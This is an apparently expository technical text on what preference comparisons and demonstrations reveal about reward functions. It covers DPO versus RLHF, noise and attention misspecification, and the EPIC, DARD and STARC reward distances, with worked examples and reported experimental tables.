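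The scale of the rewards comes from an assumption about noise. The formula follows if a person adds a random error with a fixed spread to each reward and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors were half as large, rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) would produce the same frequencies, so we can't tell from the data whether the rewards and errors are both small or both large.

### What different kinds of comparison reveal

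Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function unlimited preference data would determine in a Markov decision process. Their results cover comparisons of whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state, and of fragments, which are finite stretches taken from any point in a trajectory.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
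| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments | At least positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless ranking of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly positive scaling and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |

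The noiseless ranking of fragments also does not determine the rewards of impossible transitions, and no source that uses whole trajectories determines the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. The results for noisy choices assume logistic noise of a known size.

Noisy choices between fragments determine the reward of each step because a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. With whole trajectories, shaping lowers every return by the potential of the starting state, so it doesn't change any comparison if all starting states have the same potential. Language-model data usually include only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own potential, which is the prompt-only shift f(x).

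The result for fragments also assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward earned so far. Kim and colleagues argue that people instead imagine how an unfinished piece of reasoning will continue. Suppose people add the value they expect from the last state to the reward so far. If both fragments start in the same state, a learner that ignores the added value will recover a shaped reward, with the expected value as its potential.

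Noisy choices reveal more about rewards than a perfect ranking does. A perfect ranking of A, B and C is the same whether their rewards are (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1.5, 2). With logistic noise, raising B's reward from 1 to 1.5 makes people choose B over A 82% of the time instead of 73%, and C over B 62% of the time instead of 73%, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

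Preferences over lotteries determine the relative sizes of reward gaps without a noise model. Suppose a person chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. The gamble is better when p is above 0.5 if the rewards of A, B and C are (0, 1, 2), and when p is above 0.75 if they are (0, 1.5, 2). Multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change either threshold. Lotteries therefore determine the policy ordering but not the aligned policy for a given β, which also depends on the scale of the rewards.

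### What the data leave open, the aligned policy ignores

Two reward functions produce the same Bradley–Terry choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a shift that depends only on the prompt. With β and the reference policy fixed, they produce the same aligned policy under the same condition. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the aligned policy, but they determine the reward function only up to such a shift. This result holds only if people choose with noise of the assumed form and size, and comparisons link every response the reference policy can produce.

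Rafailov and colleagues used this match in 2023 to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts the previous section's formula for the reward in terms of the aligned policy into the Bradley–Terry model. The β log Z(x) term cancels, which leaves

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log[ π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] ).

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This avoids calculating Z(x), a sum over all possible responses, and training doesn't need to generate new text. In the running example, the log-ratios of C and B differ by 1, which gives the correct frequency of 73.1%.

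In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. On one summarization task, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement learning method PPO at its best setting.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning come apart

The usual alternative to DPO is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model first and then trains the policy on it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* claims that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the aligned policy assigns the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other response. A poor reference policy can violate this condition. For example, if the reference policy gives the preferred response only 10% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and β =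 1, then the aligned policy gives that response 23% of the time, although people prefer it 73% of the time.

But the paper's equations give the same 23% for DPO, if the choice frequencies are exact and the policy can take any form. In this example, both methods reach a policy that favours the worse response, because the penalty outweighs the reward. The paper is right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a policy that favours the better response. Here the loss keeps falling as the probability of the better response rises from 10% to 23%.

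The two methods give different results when the policy can't represent every probability distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those that some available policy can express. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

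Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1, DPO matches this gap by setting θ close to 1. This lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 9%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. Maximising expected reward minus the KL penalty with the correct reward function would set θ close to −1 and raise the probability of the best response to about 66%. The preference data contain no errors, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

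*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF can fail when the reward model can't express the true reward, even if the policy class contains the optimal policy. DPO can still succeed in this case.

### When people choose differently from the model

The mildest error is assuming the wrong noise level. If people are twice as consistent as the model assumes, so that they choose with probability σ(2 × gap), the learned gaps are twice the true ones. The highest-reward response stays the same, but the aligned policy changes as if the developer had halved β. Doubling β would undo this, but the developer can't tell from preference data alone that it is needed.

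Assuming the wrong noise curve distorts the gaps between learned rewards. Suppose people choose at random in one comparison out of five. The preferred response then can't win more than 90% of the time, and a learner that assumes purely logistic noise will estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.78 and a true gap of 5 as 2.14. At β = 1, the aligned policy should multiply the odds of a response that is better by 5 by about 148, but with the learned reward it multiplies them by only 8.5. The learned reward still ranks the two responses correctly, so the error doesn't affect someone who just picks the better one. Under a KL penalty, however, the sizes of the gaps matter, and no single change to β can correct both.

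If the noise varies between comparisons, even the inferred ranking can be wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people who pay more attention to some pairs than to others. It multiplies the reward gap in each pair by an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to notice. A factor that is the same for every pair only rescales the rewards, but if the factor varies, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank a worse response above a better one, even if most people choose correctly in every pair.

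Suppose response B is obviously better than response A, while response C is better than both in ways that are hard to spot. People prefer B to A 73% of the time, but they prefer C to A and C to B only 55% of the time. If all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their total wins. B wins 73% of its comparisons with A and 45% of those with C, while C wins 55% of its comparisons with each. The fit therefore ranks B first, even though people prefer C to B more often than not.

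Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain that when no reward function fits all the choices, the fitted one is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the developer had collected mostly comparisons of B with C, the reward function fitted to the same people's choices would have ranked C first.

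A developer can detect some of these problems by checking whether preferences among three options are consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of C over B plus those of B over A must equal those of C over A. In this example, the first two are 0.2 and 1, which add up to 1.2, but the third is 0.2. Xing found such inconsistencies, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, so no single score per model can reproduce those votes exactly. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but differences in taste between voters could too.

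Passing the check doesn't prove that the reward is right. If people favour a familiar format by a constant amount, the fit adds that amount to the reward of every response in the format. If a developer builds each pair by drawing the winner from one generator and the loser independently from another, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whatever the generators produce. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned reward is then the log of the ratio of the first generator's probability of producing a response to the second's.

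Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the attention problem. A 55% preference fits a reward gap of 0.2 with full attention just as well as a gap of 2 with a tenth of the attention. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish these cases. Even finding out which response is better takes about a hundred times as many comparisons when attention falls to a tenth.

### Scores from different prompts

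Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the shift f(x), so they don't determine whether a response to one prompt should score higher than a response to another. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to prompts about cooking leaves all the comparisons and the aligned policy unchanged, but a filter that keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a data set would keep more of those responses. The shift can also change which of two different sets of prompts has the higher average reward. It doesn't change the difference in average reward between two policies on the same prompts, because it cancels.

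*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested such filters on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Thresholds didn't transfer well between data sets. For five of the six main reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of another data set.

The per-prompt shifts that preferences don't determine still contained useful information. Keeping the top 30% of responses by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the prompt's average score on separately generated responses. This can't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, the drop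 was 0.15 to 0.33 points. A network shares its weights across prompts, so it may learn something about which prompts have good responses even though the training objective doesn't require this.

Training on average ratings made this information more reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's responses as well as the rating differences between those responses. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points over training on the differences alone. It also lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%, so anyone choosing a filter by that accuracy alone would have picked the worse one. The method assumes that ratings mean the same thing for different prompts.

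People can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If such comparisons connect all the prompts, preferences determine the reward function up to one constant for the whole data set. This assumes that people can make these comparisons sensibly, and with the same noise as when both responses answer the same prompt.

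### Responses nobody compared

Preference data constrain the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If the responses to a prompt fall into two groups with no comparison between them, adding a different constant to each group's rewards fits the data equally well but can change the aligned policy. Any reward fits the data for a response with no comparisons, so the reward the network assigns it depends entirely on generalisation.

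Suppose the reference policy also produces a fourth response, D, 1% of the time, with the probabilities of the other three scaled down accordingly. D never appears in the data, and the network happens to give it a reward of 5. At β = 1, the aligned policy produces D about 35% of the time. If the compared responses were sampled from the reference policy, D would eventually appear, but a data set with only a few responses per prompt will usually not include it.

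### Adding information to the choices

Several methods try to recover more about the reward function than ordinary comparisons can determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models people's opinions of each response as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Comparisons can't determine both, because multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The method therefore adds two labels, called anchors, for whether a response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold.

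Two anchors are enough to determine a response's mean and spread. For example, if a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84.1% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, its mean and spread must both be 1. Because all prompts share the thresholds, the anchors also fix the shifts between prompts. The proof assumes a normal distribution and correct labels. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the learned scale depends on the scales of those models.

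*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signs of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly a person chose or how many annotators agreed. The method groups similar comparisons, for instance all those by one annotator, and ranks them by strength within the group. It then fits rewards so that the gaps between the two responses in each comparison follow this ranking. Its only assumption about the signal is that a stronger preference gives a stronger signal within each group. In simulations with response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to reach the same accuracy. Ranking the gaps can correct nonlinear distortions of the reward, but at best it identifies the reward up to a positive affine map, so the scale relative to β remains undetermined.

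*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the probability of choosing a response rises with the reward gap, along an unknown curve that is the same for all comparisons. This can be enough because reward gaps add up. If B's reward is 1 above A's and C's is 1 above B's, then C's must be 2 above A's, and a nonlinear rescaling would break this sum. With three or more responses per prompt and enough variety in the gaps, the data determine the reward up to one positive scale factor and a shift that depends only on the prompt.

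Kallus limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy instead of fixing β, so the unknown scale of the reward no longer affects the aligned policy. In the running example, the aligned policy has a divergence of 0.323. With that as the limit, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4) lead to the same policy, because the matching β is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. With β fixed at 1, they would lead to different policies. The guarantees require that the available policies include the optimal one and that the comparisons cover the reference policy's responses. The method assumes that all comparisons share one noise curve, so it doesn't solve the problem of uneven attention.

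### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a demonstrator does. If the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, even complete knowledge of the policy determines the reward function only up to potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues proved the same for a demonstrator who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage.

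Skalse and colleagues, citing Cao and others (2021), note that demonstrations in several environments can narrow down the reward function. A redistribution of reward that leaves expected reward unchanged under one set of transition probabilities usually changes it under another.

Demonstrators with different discounts can also help tell reward functions apart, because the shaping bonus depends on the discount. Suppose the robot's second room has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0. At γ = 0.9, the robot gains 9 for entering the room and loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. At γ = 0.3, the same rewards add 9 − 3 = 6 to the return from turning right. A demonstrator with this discount would turn left under the original rewards, where left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.9, but would turn right under the edited rewards.

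This reasoning assumes that each demonstrator discounts every further step by the same factor, but people seem to discount the near future more steeply than the far future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of demonstrators who discount this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

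## Distances between reward functions: EPIC, DARD and STARC

A learned reward function almost never matches the true one exactly, even after allowing for shaping and scaling, so a developer needs to know how far apart the two are, not only whether they are equivalent. EPIC, DARD and STARC measure this distance without training a policy. All three give a distance of zero between a reward function and its scaled and shaped copies. Only STARC is zero if and only if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and only STARC has a proof that a small distance rules out a large loss relative to the available returns.

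### Why subtracting the rewards misleads

Skalse and colleagues point out that the size of the difference between two reward functions, measured for example with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), can be a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a function that is far from the original but ranks policies the same way. Multiplying by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

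Many researchers instead use the rollout method, which trains a policy on the learned reward and scores it with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that this is slow and that a bad result may come from a bad reward or from training that failed on a good one. A good result can also mislead. For example, a user may prefer A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

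EPIC and its successors, DARD and STARC, compare two reward functions in three steps. Canonicalisation replaces each reward function with one standard member of its equivalence class, which removes shaping. Normalisation divides the result by its size, which removes scale. The last step measures the distance between the two results. This gives a pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between two different objects. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders such measures by strictness, from agreement on the best action to agreement on the full reward structure. The three distances lie between these extremes.

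### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The developer chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. If S and S' are two states drawn independently from the first, and A is an action drawn from the second, the canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ].

If the potential of s rises by 1, the reward for this transition and the average reward for leaving s both fall by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with s' cancels the effect of the potential of s' in the same way, and the last term removes a constant that the averages introduce.

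The Pearson distance then takes care of normalising and measuring in one step. It is

√( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between a hall and a room, with γ = 0.5. The first reward function gives 4 for moving from the hall to the room. The second doubles the first and adds shaping with a potential of 10 in the room and 0 in the hall. The third gives 4 for moving from the room to the hall. All four transitions are equally likely in the coverage distribution.

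| Transition | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | First, canonical | Second, canonical | Third, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Hall to room | 4 | 13 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Room to hall | 0 | −10 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stay in room | 0 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Under the first reward, moves that start in the hall earn 2 on average, moves that start in the room earn 0, and the overall average is 1, counting staying in place as a move. The canonical reward for moving from the hall to the room is 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

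The second canonical reward is twice the first, so their correlation is 1 and their EPIC distance is 0. The first and third have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.45. Subtracting the raw rewards would give 14.4 for the equivalent pair and 5.7 for the other, wrongly placing the equivalent pair further apart.

The first and third reward functions share a best policy, which is to move back and forth forever. EPIC still assigns them a positive distance because they differ on other policies. An agent that starts in the hall, enters the room and stays there earns 4 under the first and 0 under the third.

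### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Regret is how much return, by the true reward, an agent loses when a developer chooses its policy using another reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that if π_A and π_B are optimal for R_A and R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the L2 size of the reward function. The number K depends on the coverage distribution. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution misses a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the bound fails.

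The canonical form doesn't use transition probabilities, so one distance bounds the regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The rollout method measures regret only where the developer tests the policy.

The bound is loose, however, because with uniform coverage K can be as large as the number of possible transitions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. At γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖R_A‖ D is then about 1.3 million. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of the loss at a distance of 0.05.

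No matching lower bound holds in all environments. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies get the same return there, so regret is zero for any two reward functions, however far apart they are.

### Tests of EPIC

In a 3 × 3 grid world, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that looked very different but was a rescaled and shaped copy of it. It gave 0.27 between two rewards called Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid a fall with a penalty of 4. Rollouts in the world without slipping could have led a developer to treat Path and Cliff as equivalent.

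A larger test used PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from synthetic data: one by regression on reward labels, one from preferences, and two from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

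| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
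| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even in the maze that wasn't used to learn them. They are less useful for ranking the two good rewards. The preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it led to a higher return after the wall moved.

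Mirage shows how much the measured distance depends on which transitions the distribution covers. An agent acting at random seldom reaches the false goal and an expert never has a reason to go there, so the reward looks nearly perfect under either distribution. The mixture reveals the problem because it switches between expert and random actions, which takes the agent past the wall and then off course. Gleave and colleagues note that every black-box test has this weakness, including rollouts.

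EPIC is also fast. On PointMass, a simpler task in which the agent moves along a line, a rough version of it made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards would have taken more than four hours.

On that task, a simpler method that correlates the returns of whole episodes wrongly gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Shaping shifts each return by the potential of the starting state, and the episodes began in different states. This problem can also affect scores based on ranking trajectories, such as the TAC score that *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses to judge learned rewards without training policies on them.

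All these methods need a second reward function to compare against. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* considers the distances particularly suitable when a data set includes the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a true reward, a developer can group reward models trained by different methods and trust the larger groups more. This assumes that the models don't share a mistake, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same people.

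### Rewards for things that can't happen

EPIC draws S and S' independently, so it uses the reward for moving between any two states, even when the move is impossible. This is a serious problem for learned reward functions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such an event, so the network's reward for it is arbitrary, but EPIC still uses that reward to compute the canonical form.

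Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'') ].

Here S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. If we put the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) into this formula in place of R, it becomes

[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + [γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s')] − [γΦ(S') − Φ(s)] − [γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S')],

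and everything cancels. The last term of the canonical form still asks about moves from S' to S'', which may be impossible, but these states are at least close together. DARD then uses the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, where a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. One of their rewards was a shaped copy of the true reward that returned random noise for impossible transitions. The distances below were computed from data collected by taking random actions.

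| Task | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

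On Reacher, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was under EPIC, although the preference reward led to a far worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the difference between 0.050 and 0.064 barely indicated how much the returns would differ. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression model on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance fell to 0.027 on Reacher and 0.014 on Bouncing Balls. This supports their explanation that EPIC failed because it evaluated the models on transitions unlike their training data.

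DARD needs a model of the environment, though a learned one gave nearly the same distances in most cases. It also lacks EPIC's protection against changes in the dynamics, because a difference between two rewards on impossible transitions can matter once those transitions become possible. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with small time steps and a smooth reward. Subtracting the neighbours' average then leaves little except the reward model's noise.

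### STARC: comparing advantages

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes S'-redistribution, the third kind of change that preserves the policy ordering, while EPIC and DARD do not. Skalse and colleagues require a canonicalisation that is linear, changes a reward function only by shaping and redistribution, and gives two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only by those two changes. STARC is a family of distances because one can choose any norm to normalise the results and any norm to measure the final distance.

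The easiest canonicalisation to compute starts from a fixed policy, for example one that acts at random. With V as the value function of that policy under R, it is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') ],

where the average runs over the next states S' that can follow s and a. Since E[R + γV(S')] is Q(s, a), the right-hand side is the advantage of the action under the fixed policy, which neither shaping nor redistribution changes. Skalse and colleagues call this method Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL.

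Canonicalising removes most of the information in a reward function. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the canonical reward functions form a space of only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions.

The robot at the junction, with the useless button in the second room, shows what the distance measures. After an earlier edit to its rewards, turning right and finishing was still the best policy, but the ranking of the other policies changed. If the fixed policy chooses by a fair coin toss in both places, the advantages are as follows.

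| Action | Original rewards | Edited rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Press the button | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Turn right | +0.175 | +4.775 |
| Turn left | −0.175 | −4.775 |

Dividing each column by its L2 norm and taking the L2 distance between them gives 1.25, on a scale where 0 means the same policy ordering and 2 means the reverse. The distance is large even though the best policy is the same, because the original rewards mostly concern what happens in the room, while the edited ones mostly concern which way to turn.

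### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by the worst thing that can happen when a developer relies on R₂ and the true reward is R₁. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that is at least as good according to R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all such pairs of policies,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

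The bracket is the range of returns that the environment allows under the true reward. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to that range. This guarantee covers every pair of policies, so it also applies when training stops early.

A distance is complete if it has a constant L > 0 that works in the other direction. For all reward functions, there must be some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

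J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness therefore means that when the distance between two reward functions is large, the worst-case regret is large too. The definition also requires the distance to be zero between any two reward functions that each give all policies the same expected return.

In the robot example, consider a policy that turns right 91% of the time and always finishes if it reaches the room. It returns about 2.55 under the original rewards and 9.1 under the edited ones. A policy that always turns right and presses the button also returns 9.1 under the edited rewards, but 0 under the original ones. The original returns range from 0 to 2.7, so a developer who treats the two policies as equally good could lose 94% of the range. The distance of 1.25 fairly reflects this risk, although a developer who trained to the best policy would lose nothing.

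Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness starts from the standardised rewards, which are the canonical rewards after normalisation. If two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, each policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy with an equal or higher return under one reward can therefore lower the return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001, the maximum loss is 0.04. On the original scale, the bound also depends on the range of returns.

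To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues again use the flat surfaces of equal return in the space of occupancy measures. When the distance between two reward functions is positive, their surfaces cross at an angle of at least some fixed multiple of that distance. Two policies near the crossing then have the same return under R₂ but different returns under the true reward R₁, and this difference grows with the angle.

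Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, the worst loss as a share of the range is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. If d₁ is also sound and d₂ is also complete, the same argument with the roles swapped gives d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, for their definition of regret and in environments with finitely many states and actions, we shouldn't expect to improve on STARC substantially. The constants in STARC's regret bounds depend on the environment and may be large, so two STARC distances can still rank two reward models differently by how close they are to the true reward function.

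### Why EPIC has a regret bound and is still not sound

EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, while the bound required for soundness multiplies it by the range of returns. The size can be much larger than the range, because a reward function may give very large rewards that average out or that are for transitions that never happen.

In the example of the hall and the room, suppose the agent chooses one of them as its next location and always gets there. The first reward function gives +1 for choosing the room and −1 for choosing the hall, and the second reverses these rewards. Both also give +100 for choosing the hall but ending up in the room and −100 for choosing the room but ending up in the hall, though neither can happen. If the coverage distribution is uniform over all eight combinations of current location, choice and outcome, the correlation between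 the canonical rewards is 0.9998, and the EPIC distance is 0.01.

Yet the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. With γ = 0.5, returns range from −2 to 2 under both, so regret cannot exceed 4. EPIC's regret bound holds, but it is above 100. The STARC distance is 2, the maximum with L2 norms, because impossible transitions do not affect it.

The general proof likewise shrinks two opposite reward functions and adds the same large redistribution to both, which makes their EPIC distance arbitrarily small. Calculating the correlation over possible transitions only can avoid the problem in the example, but not in general, because the canonical form still averages over impossible transitions. If both functions give very large rewards to some of these, the shared part can still outweigh the difference.

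EPIC isn't complete either. The earlier two reward functions, which swap the rewards 1 and 0.5, rank all policies the same way in every environment, but their EPIC distance is about 0.36 with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions.

DARD has a related problem, because it can depend on rewards for steps that can't happen. Skalse and colleagues describe three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does, with a reward of 0 for every possible step. In this environment, all policies tie under two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps, but DARD gives a positive distance between them. Skalse and colleagues also note that DARD's canonical form isn't in general a shaped version of the original reward, and that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

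### Tests in random environments

To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They drew pairs of random reward functions, some of them rescaled, shifted or shaped, and moved from one to the other in 16 steps so that the test included both similar and very different rewards. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the regret of using the optimal policy for one reward under the other, averaged over both directions, and then measured how well more than 200 distances correlated with this regret.

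| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | Correlation with regret, L1 norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| STARC, using VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. Each column uses the same norm to normalise and to measure distance. Without normalising, plain subtraction with the L2 norm had a correlation of only 0.304. Normalising matters even more after canonicalising, since VAL without normalising reached just 0.146.

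The choice of norm can matter as much as the choice of canonicalisation. Among the normalised STARC distances, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, although in theory they are all equivalent up to constants. The best single result, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC family. It removed only shaping but weighted each transition by its probability, which probably has much the same effect as removing redistribution. With the same combination of norms, DARD reached 0.861.

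This setting favours STARC over EPIC because the dynamics were known and fixed, so EPIC's independence from them brought no benefit. The test also measured regret only between optimal policies, while the theorems concern the worst case over all policies. The correlations therefore indicate how useful the distances are for prediction but don't test the theorems directly.

### Estimating the distance from samples

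When an environment has too many transitions to list, a developer can train a neural network to approximate V for the fixed policy and estimate the averages from samples. Skalse and colleagues used this method to compare several rewards with the true one in Reacher, an environment with continuous states and actions. Exact distances would range from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
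|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | small | 1.26 |
| A random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

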